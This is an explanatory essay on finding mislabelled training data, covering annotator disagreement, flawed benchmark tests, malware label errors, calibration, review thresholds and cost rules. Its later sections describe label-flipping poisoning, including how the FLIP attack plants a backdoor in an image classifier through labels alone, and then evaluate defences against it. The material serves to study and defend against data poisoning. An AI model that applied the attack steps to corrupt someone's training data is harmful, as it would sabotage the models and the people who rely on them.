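Asking annotators for their reasons can help separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text makes a statement true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Four annotators labelled 500 text-statement pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their explanation.

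According to the text in one pair, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. The statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called the statement false because the text mentions cents, but later rejected that reasoning because the text gives no maximum price. The label therefore counted as an error. Two of the other annotators had accepted the explanation, so a rule based on colleagues' opinions would have kept the label.

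The annotators gave the 500 pairs 878 labels, counting each distinct label once per pair. By this test, 129 were errors and 749 were valid, an average of 1.5 valid labels per pair. Weber-Genzel and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and most datasets probably contain fewer such pairs.

They then tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors. Ranking labels by their average probability during training put about 24 errors in the top 100, compared with 15 expected from a random order. GPT-4, which could also read the explanations, put 46 there, about as many as ranking by the number of approvals from other annotators. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. For the methods based on training probabilities, roughly half or more of the top 100 were valid labels on pairs that had several valid labels, so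 a review queue built this way contains more contested examples than errors.

The same procedure could help with the program that shows adverts and tracks users, which one vendor calls malicious and another merely unwanted. If both vendors recorded their reasons and still stood by them after a second look, a reviewer would know that they disagree about the definition of malware, which changing either label would not resolve.

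### A faulty answer key

A benchmark's answer key is also a set of labels, and a good model can disagree with it for the same reasons. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, and it uses automated tests that the model can't see to check each solution. This setup has no confidence score, but when a strong model keeps failing a problem, either the model or the tests could be wrong.

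OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests, the problem description or both for 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

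OpenAI audited only problems that the model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the other 362 may also contain flaws. The audit would be especially likely to miss tests that let a wrong solution pass, since they don't cause failures. Three experts had checked every problem when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, but their review did not prevent the flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

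Agreement with the key can also be misleading, because a model that has seen the answers can match a faulty key. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's published history.

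OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and engineers identified 249 of those (87%) as broken. Confident learning was far less precise on RVL-CDIP. The filter examined the instructions, the tests and the model's attempts, so it had evidence about why a solution had failed, which is much more information than a disagreement between a label and a prediction provides.

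### Malware flags checked by hand

In an older malware study, most of the top suspects had bad labels, but the researchers checked only ten. Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016), in *Influence Sketching*, trained a classifier on 2.3 million Windows programs that an automatic system had labelled using antivirus signatures. They ranked the files by influence, which is high when the model fits a file badly and the file's features are unusual. Then they examined by hand the ten most influential files on which the model and the label disagreed, all of which were labelled "clean" and predicted to be "malicious".

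Eight of the ten turned out to be suspicious or malicious. One was a video editor carrying the Ramnit worm, which four antivirus products had failed to detect. Another sent bulk email through hijacked computers. Others were less clear-cut, such as a program that employers use to monitor their staff. The two legitimate files were an installer for encryption software and a printer driver whose combination of system calls sometimes appears in malware.

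Nothing in these cases suggests that anyone tampered with the labels. Wojnowicz and colleagues explain that signatures rarely flag a harmless file but miss a lot of malware, especially new malware that has no signature yet. Most of the errors are therefore malicious files labeled "clean", which is also the kind of error an attacker would choose to introduce.

### How many flags are attacks

Even when there is an attack, most flags will usually have another cause. In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 files, 2,000 have label errors and an attacker has flipped the labels of another 100. Suppose that, at a confidence threshold of 0.9, the check flags 60% of the errors, 80% of the flips and 1% of the correctly labelled files.

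| Type of file | Number | Share flagged | Flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 | 53.1% |
| Label flip | 100 | 80% | 80 | 3.5% |
| Correct label | 97,900 | 1% | 979 | 43.3% |
| Total | 100,000 | 2.3% | 2,259 | 100% |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged file is an attack:

P(flip | flag) = P(flag | flip) × P(flip) / P(flag) = 0.80 × 0.001 / 0.02259 ≈ 0.035

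The check catches four fifths of the flips, but only 3.5% of the examples it flags are flips. A flag raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 3.5%, and the chance that the label is wrong for any reason from 2.1% to 56.7%. A flag is therefore a good reason to recheck the label, but it is far too weak as evidence to accuse anyone of an attack.

A better classifier would not raise the share of flags that are attacks by much. If it flagged every flip, attacks would make up 4.4% of the flags. If it instead stopped flagging correct labels, attacks would make up 6.3%, because the 1,200 honest mistakes would still be flagged. A single file's score doesn't distinguish a flip from a mistake, so an analyst needs other evidence to find the attack.

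### Signs that point to an attack

Looking at the flags together often gives useful evidence. Suppose one account sent 500 of the files, including all 100 flips, and its other 400 files are like everyone else's. The check flags 80 of the flips and about 9 of the other files, 89 in total. An honest account of the same size would get about 11 flags, and rarely more than about 17 by chance. About 90% of this account's flags are flips, compared with 3.5% of the flags in the whole collection.

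Chance can't explain 89 flags, but a badly trained annotator could produce that many. At the same flagging rates, someone who accidentally mislabels about 28% of their files would also draw 89. Error rates that high do occur. In RVL-CDIP, 31% of the "letter" labels were wrong.

The analyst therefore has to compare the attack with the best innocent explanation. Suppose that careless accounts of this kind are ten times as common as hostile ones. If both would produce 89 flags, the count doesn't change the odds, which stay at 10 to 1 in favour of carelessness, or a 9% chance of an attack. Now suppose that 80 of the flagged files belong to one malware family, and that 80% of hostile accounts would show such a concentration but only 10% of careless ones would. This evidence favours an attack by a factor of eight, so the odds become 10 to 8 and the chance of an attack rises to 44%. These figures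 are invented, and the analyst would have to estimate the real ones, probably roughly.

Multiplying in a separate factor for each suspicious sign (the same contributor, pair of classes, period and file pattern) is a mistake if one cause could produce all of them. When a team installs a faulty labelling rule, every file it mislabels may come from one source, move from one class to another, date from the same week and share the feature that triggered the rule.

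Each sign also has ordinary causes. A contributor can look suspicious because of how the work was divided. Larson and Leach gave their reviewers batches of 1,000 pages from a single category. This is sensible, but it would also concentrate one person's misunderstandings in one class. An analyst can check whether other people with the same instructions or tool made the same mistakes. If they did, the more likely cause is the instructions or the tool.

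Honest labeling errors often confuse the same two classes. In RVL-CDIP, 87% of the "invoice" pages that reviewers moved to another category became "budget" pages. The direction of an error is more informative when it is unusual for that label source. Malicious files marked "clean" are expected when the labels come from malware signatures, but would be harder to explain if a careful human analyst had assigned the labels.

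Flagged examples that cluster in time could come from a new annotator, a software update or a new malware family that antivirus companies don't detect yet. An analyst can compare the dates with deployment records and see whether the errors stop when someone fixes the tool or antivirus companies add a signature. The analyst could also rescan the files later. If the automatic label changes to "malicious" once the signatures improve, the original label was probably premature.

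Shared patterns need particular care because a backdoor trigger is also a pattern associated with a class. But a pattern can strongly affect predictions without anyone having planted it. In RVL-CDIP, identification codes from the litigation appear on 92% of the pages, and nearly all the codes on "handwritten" pages begin with a 5. A classifier using only features of these codes reached 69% accuracy, and a state-of-the-art model lost 11 percentage points of accuracy when Larson and Leach removed the codes. The analyst should find out where a shared pattern came from, for example by comparing the submitted file with an earlier copy from another source.

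The account's unflagged files may be the most informative. A careless annotator should make mistakes across many families, but the account in the example labels its other 400 files as accurately as everyone else. Misunderstanding one family could still produce that record, but it would not so easily explain an account that labels old versions of a family correctly and marks only the versions now in circulation as "benign". Asking for reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, may help an honest contributor recognise a mistake, although an attacker can also claim to have made one. Even if the flips look deliberate, the account's owner may not be responsible, because someone may have stolen the account.

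An attacker who expects the analyst to group flags by contributor can spread the flipped labels across many accounts. If 100 accounts each send 500 files, one with a flipped label, each account draws about 12 flags instead of 11, and grouping by contributor reveals nothing. The flips might still stand out when the analyst groups the flags by malware family, if the classifier hasn't learned to classify that family as benign.

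## Choosing the confidence threshold

Raising the confidence threshold produces fewer flags. A larger share of them are usually correct, but the check misses more wrong labels. Suppose that, in the collection of 100,000 files above, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 means the check flags 35% of label errors instead of 60%, 50% of label flips instead of 80%, and 0.2% of correctly labelled files instead of 1%.

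| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 | Flagged only at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | 1,200 | 700 | 500 |
| Label flips | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Correct labels | 979 | 196 | 783 |
| All flags | 2,259 | 946 | 1,313 |
| Precision (wrong labels of any kind) | 56.7% | 79.3% | 40.4% |
| Share of all wrong labels | 61.0% | 35.7% | 25.2% |
| Flips as a share of flags | 3.5% | 5.3% | 2.3% |

The stricter threshold cuts reviewing by more than half and makes each flag more reliable. But it does little to isolate the attack, since flipped labels still make up only 5.3% of the flags. The check also now misses half of the flipped labels.

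The last column is the most useful for choosing between these two thresholds. The overall precision of 57% at 0.9 overstates the benefit of lowering the threshold, because it includes the 946 files that the stricter check would flag anyway. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 means opening another 1,313 files, of which about 40% have wrong labels.

Precision doesn't always rise with the threshold. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compared ten Android malware classifiers on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. One of them, DRMD, was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1% of predictions, but only 5.5% of its most confident 10%. The labels came from antivirus verdicts, so some of these apparent mistakes may be label errors. If they are real mistakes, a very high threshold would select predictions on which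 this classifier is unusually unreliable.

### How precision changes with confidence

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, measured how often a conflict was a label error at different levels of confidence. They re-labeled existing datasets with large language models, which they did not train on the given labels, so they needed no cross-validation. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets, and the task in each example was to decide whether a text is factually consistent with a source text.

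Nahum and colleagues gave GPT-4 and PaLM 2 each example under four differently worded prompts, and the models answered 1 for "consistent" or 0 for "inconsistent". For each answer, they recorded the probability the model gave it and assigned the remainder to the other class. They then averaged the eight results, took the class with the higher average as the prediction, and used that average as the confidence. If six answers give "consistent" a probability of 0.98 and two give it 0.60, the confidence is 0.885, so two less certain answers are enough to keep an example below a threshold of 0.95.

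| Dataset | Text to check | Prediction differed from label | Label was wrong | Label errors among the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | news summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column is the fourth divided by the third. Altogether the models disagreed with about 182 of the 640 labels, and about 84 of those 182 (46%) were wrong. At this stage any disagreement counted, however unsure the models were.

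The error rates of 6–21% estimate the share of labels in the samples that were wrong. Experts examined only the conflicts, and Nahum and colleagues assumed a label was right wherever the models agreed with it. The true rates could therefore be higher, and the share of wrong labels that the models found (recall) is unknown.

The experts were two of the paper's authors. They rated the disputed examples independently and in random order, without seeing the label or the prediction, and then discussed their disagreements. Discussion raised their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) from 0.49 to 0.85. Most of the changed ratings (69%) went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", which suggests that one expert had often noticed a discrepancy that the other had missed. Hiding the labels makes the verdicts more credible, but the low initial agreement shows that many cases were hard, and another pair of experts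 might have settled some of them differently.

Nahum and colleagues sorted the conflicts into five confidence bands of roughly equal size, the top two covering 0.95 to 0.99 and above 0.99. The share of label errors rose with confidence. Above 0.95, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were human errors, and in the top band the experts sided with the models significantly more often than with the labels. Given the band sizes, about 73 conflicts must have been above 0.95, including at least 49 of the 84 known errors. The other 109 conflicts therefore contained at most 35 errors, or about one in three. A threshold of 0.95 would have cut reviewing by 60% and missed up to 42% of the errors that the experts confirmed.

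The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged example. With two classes, automatically reversing a label does more good than harm only if the label is probably wrong. Reversing all 182 disputed labels would have corrected 84 and made about 98 correct labels wrong. In a separate experiment, Nahum and colleagues deleted or reversed flagged labels in their training data before training a smaller model. Results improved as they raised the threshold, and at high confidence reversing labels worked better than deleting examples. Chaudhry and colleagues favoured recall when deleting medical images, but only 5–10% of their labels were wrong and most of their flags on the X-rays were correct. Automatic correction needs a stricter threshold when most low-confidence flags are false alarms.

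For labels on a scale, the size of the disagreement needs a threshold too. In another test, crowd workers had rated summaries from 1 to 5. Nahum and colleagues ignored one-point differences, because counting them would have flagged more than half of the data.

Precision rose fairly clearly with confidence for Llama 3 but less clearly for Mistral. A confidence of 0.95 can therefore be strong evidence from one model and weak evidence from another.

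### Calibration

To find out what a model's confidence is worth, a team can have analysts verify a random sample of files and compare the model's confidence with how often it was right. Here are invented results for 1,000 files:

| Confidence in the predicted class | Files | Average confidence | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 100 | 61% | 58% |
| 0.70–0.90 | 150 | 82% | 71% |
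| 0.90–0.99 | 250 | 96% | 84% |
| above 0.99 | 500 | 99.7% | 93% |

This model is overconfident throughout. When its confidence is above 0.99, it is wrong 7% of the time, rather than the 0.3% its confidence implies. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of files in each row, is 8.3 percentage points.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression are two standard ways to convert a model's confidence into a more accurate probability. Both learn the conversion from verified examples, and neither requires retraining the model.

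Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the model's score for a class, such as the log odds. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and 0.90 becomes 0.75. Changing *b* shifts all the probabilities towards one class or the other.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never fall, without assuming a particular curve. If three neighbouring groups of equal size are right 71%, 84% and 80% of the time, the method merges the last two and gives both a probability of 0.82.

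Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. As Herzog and colleagues point out, a model that is right 85% of the time and assigns 0.85 to every prediction has an expected calibration error of zero, but its scores are useless for deciding what to review. They also note that any correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores doesn't change which predictions rank highest.

Calibration can still change which labels look most suspicious, because a label check ranks examples by the probability of their *given* label. Suppose a spam filter gives one message a 0.30 probability of being spam and another 0.60. The first is labeled "spam", so its label scores 0.30, and the second is labeled "legitimate", so its label scores 0.40. The first message looks more suspicious because its score is lower. If the filter underestimates the probability of spam, calibration might raise the two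 probabilities to 0.50 and 0.78, which keeps them in the same order. But the label scores become 0.50 and 0.22, so the second message now looks more suspicious.

### Unfair flagging of minority classes

That kind of bias is common when one class is rare. A classifier trained mostly on legitimate messages tends to be overconfident about them and underconfident about spam, so correct "spam" labels get low scores.

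Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, illustrate this with "two moons", a standard toy dataset whose points form two interlocking crescents. They drew 100 points, 90% from one crescent and 10% from the other, and flipped five labels in each class. Then they ranked the points by area under the margin. Without calibration, the ten lowest-scoring points all came from the minority class. With calibration, the ten came from both classes and no longer included correctly labelled minority points that the first ranking would have discarded.

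The results were similar on real text messages, 90% of them legitimate, which keyword rules had labelled. Without calibration, the five most suspicious messages all had the label "spam", and three of them really were spam. With calibration, four of the five had the label "legitimate", and two of those were adverts for a new phone that the rules had missed. The number of wrong labels in the top five rose only from two to three, which means little by itself, but the second list included spam labelled as legitimate, which is the more serious mistake for a spam filter.

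For their main experiment, Chibane and colleagues used 19 text and tabular datasets from the benchmark by George and colleagues, in which imperfect labelling rules made 3–50% of the labels wrong. For each of four detectors, they removed the lowest-scoring examples, trained a new classifier on the rest, and measured its loss on clean test data. The table shows the number of datasets on which calibration improved the final loss, left it the same or worsened it.

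| Detector | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the margin | 15 / 3 / 1 | 14 / 3 / 2 |
| Out-of-sample confidence in the label | 12 / 3 / 4 | 14 / 2 / 3 |
| Share of classifiers that agree with the label | 13 / 3 / 3 | 12 / 5 / 2 |
| Training loss | 14 / 2 / 3 | 16 / 2 / 1 |

All eight improvements were statistically significant, but their size varied widely. On a set of Yelp reviews, isotonic regression cut the loss for area under the margin from 0.54 to 0.32, almost as low as the 0.31 from training only on correctly labelled reviews. On eight of the 19 datasets, the same combination changed the loss too little to show at the two decimal places reported.

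Chibane and colleagues measured the final classifier's performance, not the precision of the flags, so these results don't directly show that calibration makes flags more accurate. On one dataset, Bioresponse, the calibrated pipeline reached a loss of 0.67, better than the 0.72 from training on exactly the correctly labelled examples, so finding errors can't fully explain the result there. Still, across the datasets, the calibrated detectors removed minority examples at about the same rate as the rest, while the uncalibrated ones removed them at a higher rate. This is good evidence that calibration reduces unfair flagging.

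Calibration works best with a clean set of verified examples. If the calibration labels contain the same errors as the training labels, the method adjusts confidence to match the chance that the source assigns a label rather than the chance that the label is right. For example, if the source marks 30% of one malware family "benign", a model calibrated on its labels would learn to rate that family only 70% likely to be malicious, and the wrong labels would look less suspicious. In the experiments, calibrating on faulty labels was not significantly worse than skipping calibration, but a clean set was usually better.

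The clean set can be small. Chibane and colleagues started to see a benefit with dozens of examples and little further gain after a few hundred. However, they also used verified examples to choose other settings, including how much of the data to remove, from 10% to 90%. A random sample of a few dozen files may contain only two or three from a rare class, so a team that cares about that class should verify extra examples of it and correct for the oversampling.

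### One cut-off or one for each class

A team can apply one confidence threshold to every example or set a separate one for each class. Alternatively, it can decide in advance how many examples to review, or stop when another review would cost more than it is worth.

A single cut-off is easy to explain and apply, and two teams using it with the same model will flag the same files. But if the model is poorly calibrated, the cut-off is stricter for some classes than for others. An attacker who learns the cut-off can also try to keep the model's confidence below it.

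The number of flags can change as the data change, even if the cut-off stays the same. Herzog and colleagues measured this for a related task, in which analysts receive the predictions that a malware classifier is *least* confident about. A label check flags confident predictions instead, but it also relies on scores keeping their meaning over time. At the start of each month, Herzog and colleagues set a cut-off that would have sent analysts an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. This target was 11.7% of new apps on average. The actual average was between 8.9% and 23.6%, depending on the classifier and the score. Most combinations sent too few apps, and the shortfall usually grew. A cut-off that they never updated followed the target less closely.

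Setting a separate cut-off for each class, as confident learning does, can compensate for a model that is less confident about some classes. In malware detection, the Transcendent system uses a different cut-off for each predicted class to decide which predictions to reject. According to Herzog and colleagues, its developers used labelled data to choose the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on the accepted predictions while rejecting fewer than 15% of predictions.

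Rare classes benefit most from their own cut-off, but they have the fewest examples to set it with. With 40 verified examples, the lowest-scoring 5% is two files, and one odd file can move the cut-off a long way. Flagging the same percentage of every class avoids singling out rare classes, but it is a poor rule when error rates differ between classes. In the RVL-CDIP document collection, 31% of the "letter" labels were wrong, compared with 6% of the "presentation" labels.

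Adjusting for differences in confidence between classes may not help either. Chibane and colleagues tried a correction that shifts each class's probabilities according to the model's average confidence in examples with that label. It made no difference to two of the four detectors on any of the 19 datasets, and the results for the other two were mixed. Drift makes a separate cut-off for each class harder to maintain, because classes change at different speeds. New malware families may appear every month while office software stays much the same, so the "malicious" cut-off would need updating sooner.

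### A fixed review budget

With a fixed budget, analysts review the same number of top-ranked examples each time. This keeps the workload predictable and requires only a ranking, so the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities.

With a fixed review budget, the quality of the result can vary a lot. In the 100,000-file collection, a budget of 946 files is equivalent to a threshold of 0.99. If a faulty labelling rule added 5,000 errors the next month, the team would still open 946 files and would miss nearly all of the new errors. If every label were right, it would open 946 files and find no errors. The share of the data that a budget covers can also vary widely. In the study by Herzog and colleagues, between about 1,700 and 5,600 apps arrived each month, so 400 reviews covered from 7% to 24% of them.

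The number of errors found within the budget depends on how well the score ranks the apps. Across the 16 combinations of classifier and score in that study, the 400 most uncertain apps contained 17–31% of the month's wrong predictions. Choosing at random would have found 11.7%, so every score helped, but more than two-thirds of the errors were still outside the 400 apps selected.

Drift made most of the rankings worse. Herzog and colleagues tracked the chance that a wrong prediction was scored as more uncertain than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tested two scores on identical predictions from a classifier called HCC. This chance fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six for a score that compared each app with similar training examples, but stayed at about 0.65 for the classifier's own confidence. On another dataset, one classifier's F1 rose while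 its ranking fell from 0.76 to 0.46, so a team that monitors only accuracy could miss such a decline. All of these tests used Android apps, and how fast performance declined depended heavily on the dataset, so other teams should measure drift on their own data.

If the model performs poorly on a rare class, correctly labelled examples of that class can use up the whole budget. Calibration may prevent this. Another option is to reserve part of the budget for each class, though this means skipping some higher-ranked examples in other classes.

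### A cut-off based on costs

The most principled rule is to review a label when the expected cost of leaving it alone is higher than the cost of checking it. Let *q* be the probability that the label is wrong, *r* the cost of a review and *m* the cost of missing a wrong label. If a review always settles the matter, there are two options:

cost of reviewing = *r*

expected cost of not reviewing = *q* × *m*

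Reviewing is cheaper when *qm* > *r*, which means when

*q* > *r* / *m*

With a review cost of 2 and a miss cost of 10, the cut-off is 2/10 = 0.2. The team should therefore check a label that has a 25% chance of being wrong, even though it is probably right. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle that the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, whichever class is more likely. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment although it is most likely legitimate. For the same reason, the usual software default of 0.5 is rarely the best cut-off. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the scikit-learn documentation, also describes the default as most likely not optimal.

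A common mistake is to count the analyst's time only when a review finds no error, on the grounds that flagging a wrong label was the right decision. The review takes the same time either way. Elkan criticises a well-known table of loan costs for this kind of mistake. The table assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. For label reviews, the mistake would lower the cut-off from 2/10 to 2/12, or about 0.17.

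If analysts recognise only 80% of the wrong labels they review, each review prevents less harm, and the cut-off rises to 2/(0.8 × 10) = 0.25.

The cost rule uses the probability that the label is wrong, which differs from the model's confidence. Suppose a calibrated model classifies files from their contents alone, and the label source errs at random. If the source errs on 1% of files, a conflicting label has a 20% chance of being wrong when the model's confidence is about 0.96. If the source errs on 10%, a confidence of about 0.69 gives the same 20% chance. With the same costs, the team should use a much lower confidence threshold for the less reliable source.

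In the running example, the rule gives the lower threshold. At 0.99, the team reviews 946 files and misses 1,350 wrong labels, for a total cost of 15,392. At 0.9, it reviews 2,259 files and misses 820 wrong labels, for a total cost of 12,718. The extra files are worth opening because 40% of them have wrong labels, twice the cut-off of 20%. If a miss cost only 4, the cut-off would be 50%, and the 0.99 threshold would have the lower total cost, 7,292 compared with 7,798 at 0.9.

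So far, missed flips and missed accidental errors have had the same weight, but a missed flip could do far more damage. About 2.3% of the extra files are flips. If a missed flip has a weight above about 88, finding the flips is enough to justify reviewing all 1,313 files, even if the accidental errors do no harm.

Drift affects the cost rule by changing *q*. Elkan derives a correction for the case where one class becomes more or less common but the examples within each class stay the same. For labels, the correction multiplies the odds that a label is wrong by the ratio of the new overall odds of error to the old ones. If a label has a 20% chance of being wrong when 2% of all labels are wrong, its chance rises to about 34% when the overall rate rises to 4%. The correction fails when the kinds of errors change, for instance when a new malware family fools the antivirus products that supply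 the labels. The team then needs newly verified examples.

*q* is hardest to estimate for rare classes, where a miss may also be especially harmful. If missing mislabelled ransomware does 100 units of harm, missing mislabelled adware does 5, and a review takes effort equivalent to 2, the cut-offs for review are 0.02 for ransomware and 0.4 for adware. A model that is slightly overconfident about harmless files could easily put ransomware below 0.02, so it would not be reviewed.

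If the rule recommends more reviews than the analysts can do, they should start with the labels for which *q* × *m* is highest, assuming that all reviews cost the same. A label with a 5% chance of hiding ransomware has an expected cost of 5, so it comes before a label with a 60% chance of hiding adware, whose expected cost is 3.

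## Labels changed on purpose

Many people can change the labels in a training set without touching the inputs. Crowd workers and annotation companies can because they supply the labels, and so can users who click "not spam". An intruder in an annotation company's systems could alter thousands of labels. In knowledge distillation, developers train a new model on the answers of an existing "teacher" model, so anyone who controls the teacher can change the labels too.

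In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports from Google's side that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge quantities of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figures for the damage.

His advice doesn't depend on finding the false reports. A team can limit how many examples each user contributes, and run a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed. It can also keep a "golden" dataset of known attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before launch. This dataset should reveal a general decline in accuracy, but it would miss a backdoor unless it happened to contain the trigger.

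Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from abuse is responsible for it. Google has often seen attackers boost legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users penalised. So a batch of flipped labels that favours one company's software is, on its own, weak evidence that the company flipped them.

### Relabelling by neighbours

Researchers have studied label flips since at least 2011. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* reports that Biggio and colleagues showed that year that a well-chosen set of flips can poison even a classifier trained with a method meant to be robust. Paudice and colleagues developed an early defence that gives an example the most common label among its nearest neighbours.

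To test it, Paudice and colleagues wrote an attack that flips one label at a time. At each step, the attack tries every remaining flip, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that does the most harm. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way means retraining the classifier 1,810 times, so the attack suits only small datasets. Their tests used 100 training examples and a linear classifier. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast-cancer records, by 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and by 4.5 on spam emails.

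With relabelling, the error rate stayed close to its level on clean data for the cancer records and the emails, and was only slightly higher for the digits. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels. The test used a threshold of 0.5. With two classes, the majority label among the neighbours always reaches that threshold, so every example took that label. Higher thresholds gave less protection. The defender needed a small trusted dataset to choose the number of neighbours.

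These tests were fairly easy for the defence, because the attacker did not try to hide the flips. The method also measured distances between the inputs, which wrong labels cannot distort. Later checks often measure distances between a trained model's features instead, and training on wrong labels can distort those distances badly.

### A backdoor made only of labels

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, an October 2026 preprint by Dey and Islam, shows how much harm deliberately changed labels can do. They studied FLIP, a 2023 attack by Jha, Hayase and Oh that plants a backdoor without putting the trigger in any training image.

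The attacker first trains models on a private copy of the data that contains an ordinary backdoor, with the trigger in the images, and records how the models change during training. The attacker then searches for labels that would make a new model change in the same way when trained on the unaltered images, and flips the labels for which this search most strongly favours a wrong class. The victim's model ends up behaving like one trained on images with the trigger, even though its own training images don't contain it.

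Dey and Islam flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, or 3%. In the attack meant to make the network mistake trucks for deer, it classified 99.7% of truck photographs as deer when they carried the trigger, a faint wave pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

Every flipped label is wrong, so a label check should be a good defence, but the flips may not be neatly grouped. Of the 1,500 flips in the truck attack, 1,297 were on trucks and 203 were on other classes, and 1,209 carried the label "deer".

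### The same test on different features

Dey and Islam scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. They varied only the features used to find the neighbours. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.03, because 3% of the labels were flipped.

| Source of the features | AUROC, dog to cat | AUPRC, dog to cat | AUPRC, truck to deer |
|---|---|---|---|
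| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2, a public network that never saw these labels | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on clean labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The dog-to-cat test was barely better than guessing when it used the poisoned network's features, because that network had been trained on the labels being checked. To classify the relabelled dogs as cats, the network had to learn features that placed them among the cats, so their neighbours were labelled "cat" too.

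In the last row, a small network trained on clean labels produces excellent features for this purpose, which rules out the explanation that such a network produces poor features whenever it is trained on labels. This row is only a control, since a defender with clean labels would have nothing to check.

The poisoned network's loss was somewhat better than its features at detecting flipped labels, with an AUROC of 0.757 on the dog-to-cat attack. But catching 90% of the flips by loss also meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images, more than half of the dataset.

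DINOv2 learned its features from web images, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses them reaches 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam concede that these features might separate the classes much less well on medical scans or industrial images, which they didn't test. A malware team would need a network that had learned useful features from another collection of files, and that collection could have its own problems.

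### What deletion achieved

A good ranking is useful only if the retrained model is safer, so Dey and Islam deleted the suspect images and trained the network again. Their best audit compares each image's features with the average features of every class. An image is suspicious if it is much closer to another class's average than to the average of its labeled class. Because flipped labels distort the averages, the audit drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recomputes the average.

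They compared this prototype audit, run on DINOv2 features, with SPECTRE, the defence that the FLIP paper recommends. SPECTRE searches for unusual groups of examples in the poisoned network's own features. The figures are averages over three training runs. Attack success is the share of dog or truck images containing the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
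|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The prototype audit removed the truck attack completely. In the dog attack, the network still classified about a quarter of triggered dogs as cats after the audit, although a network trained on clean labels also makes that mistake with 6.1% of them.

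Because there were only 1,500 flipped labels to find, the audit must have deleted at least 1,481 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 1,228 in the dog attack. Accuracy on ordinary images still rose, so the loss was acceptable on this dataset. It might not be if the deleted images came from a rare class.

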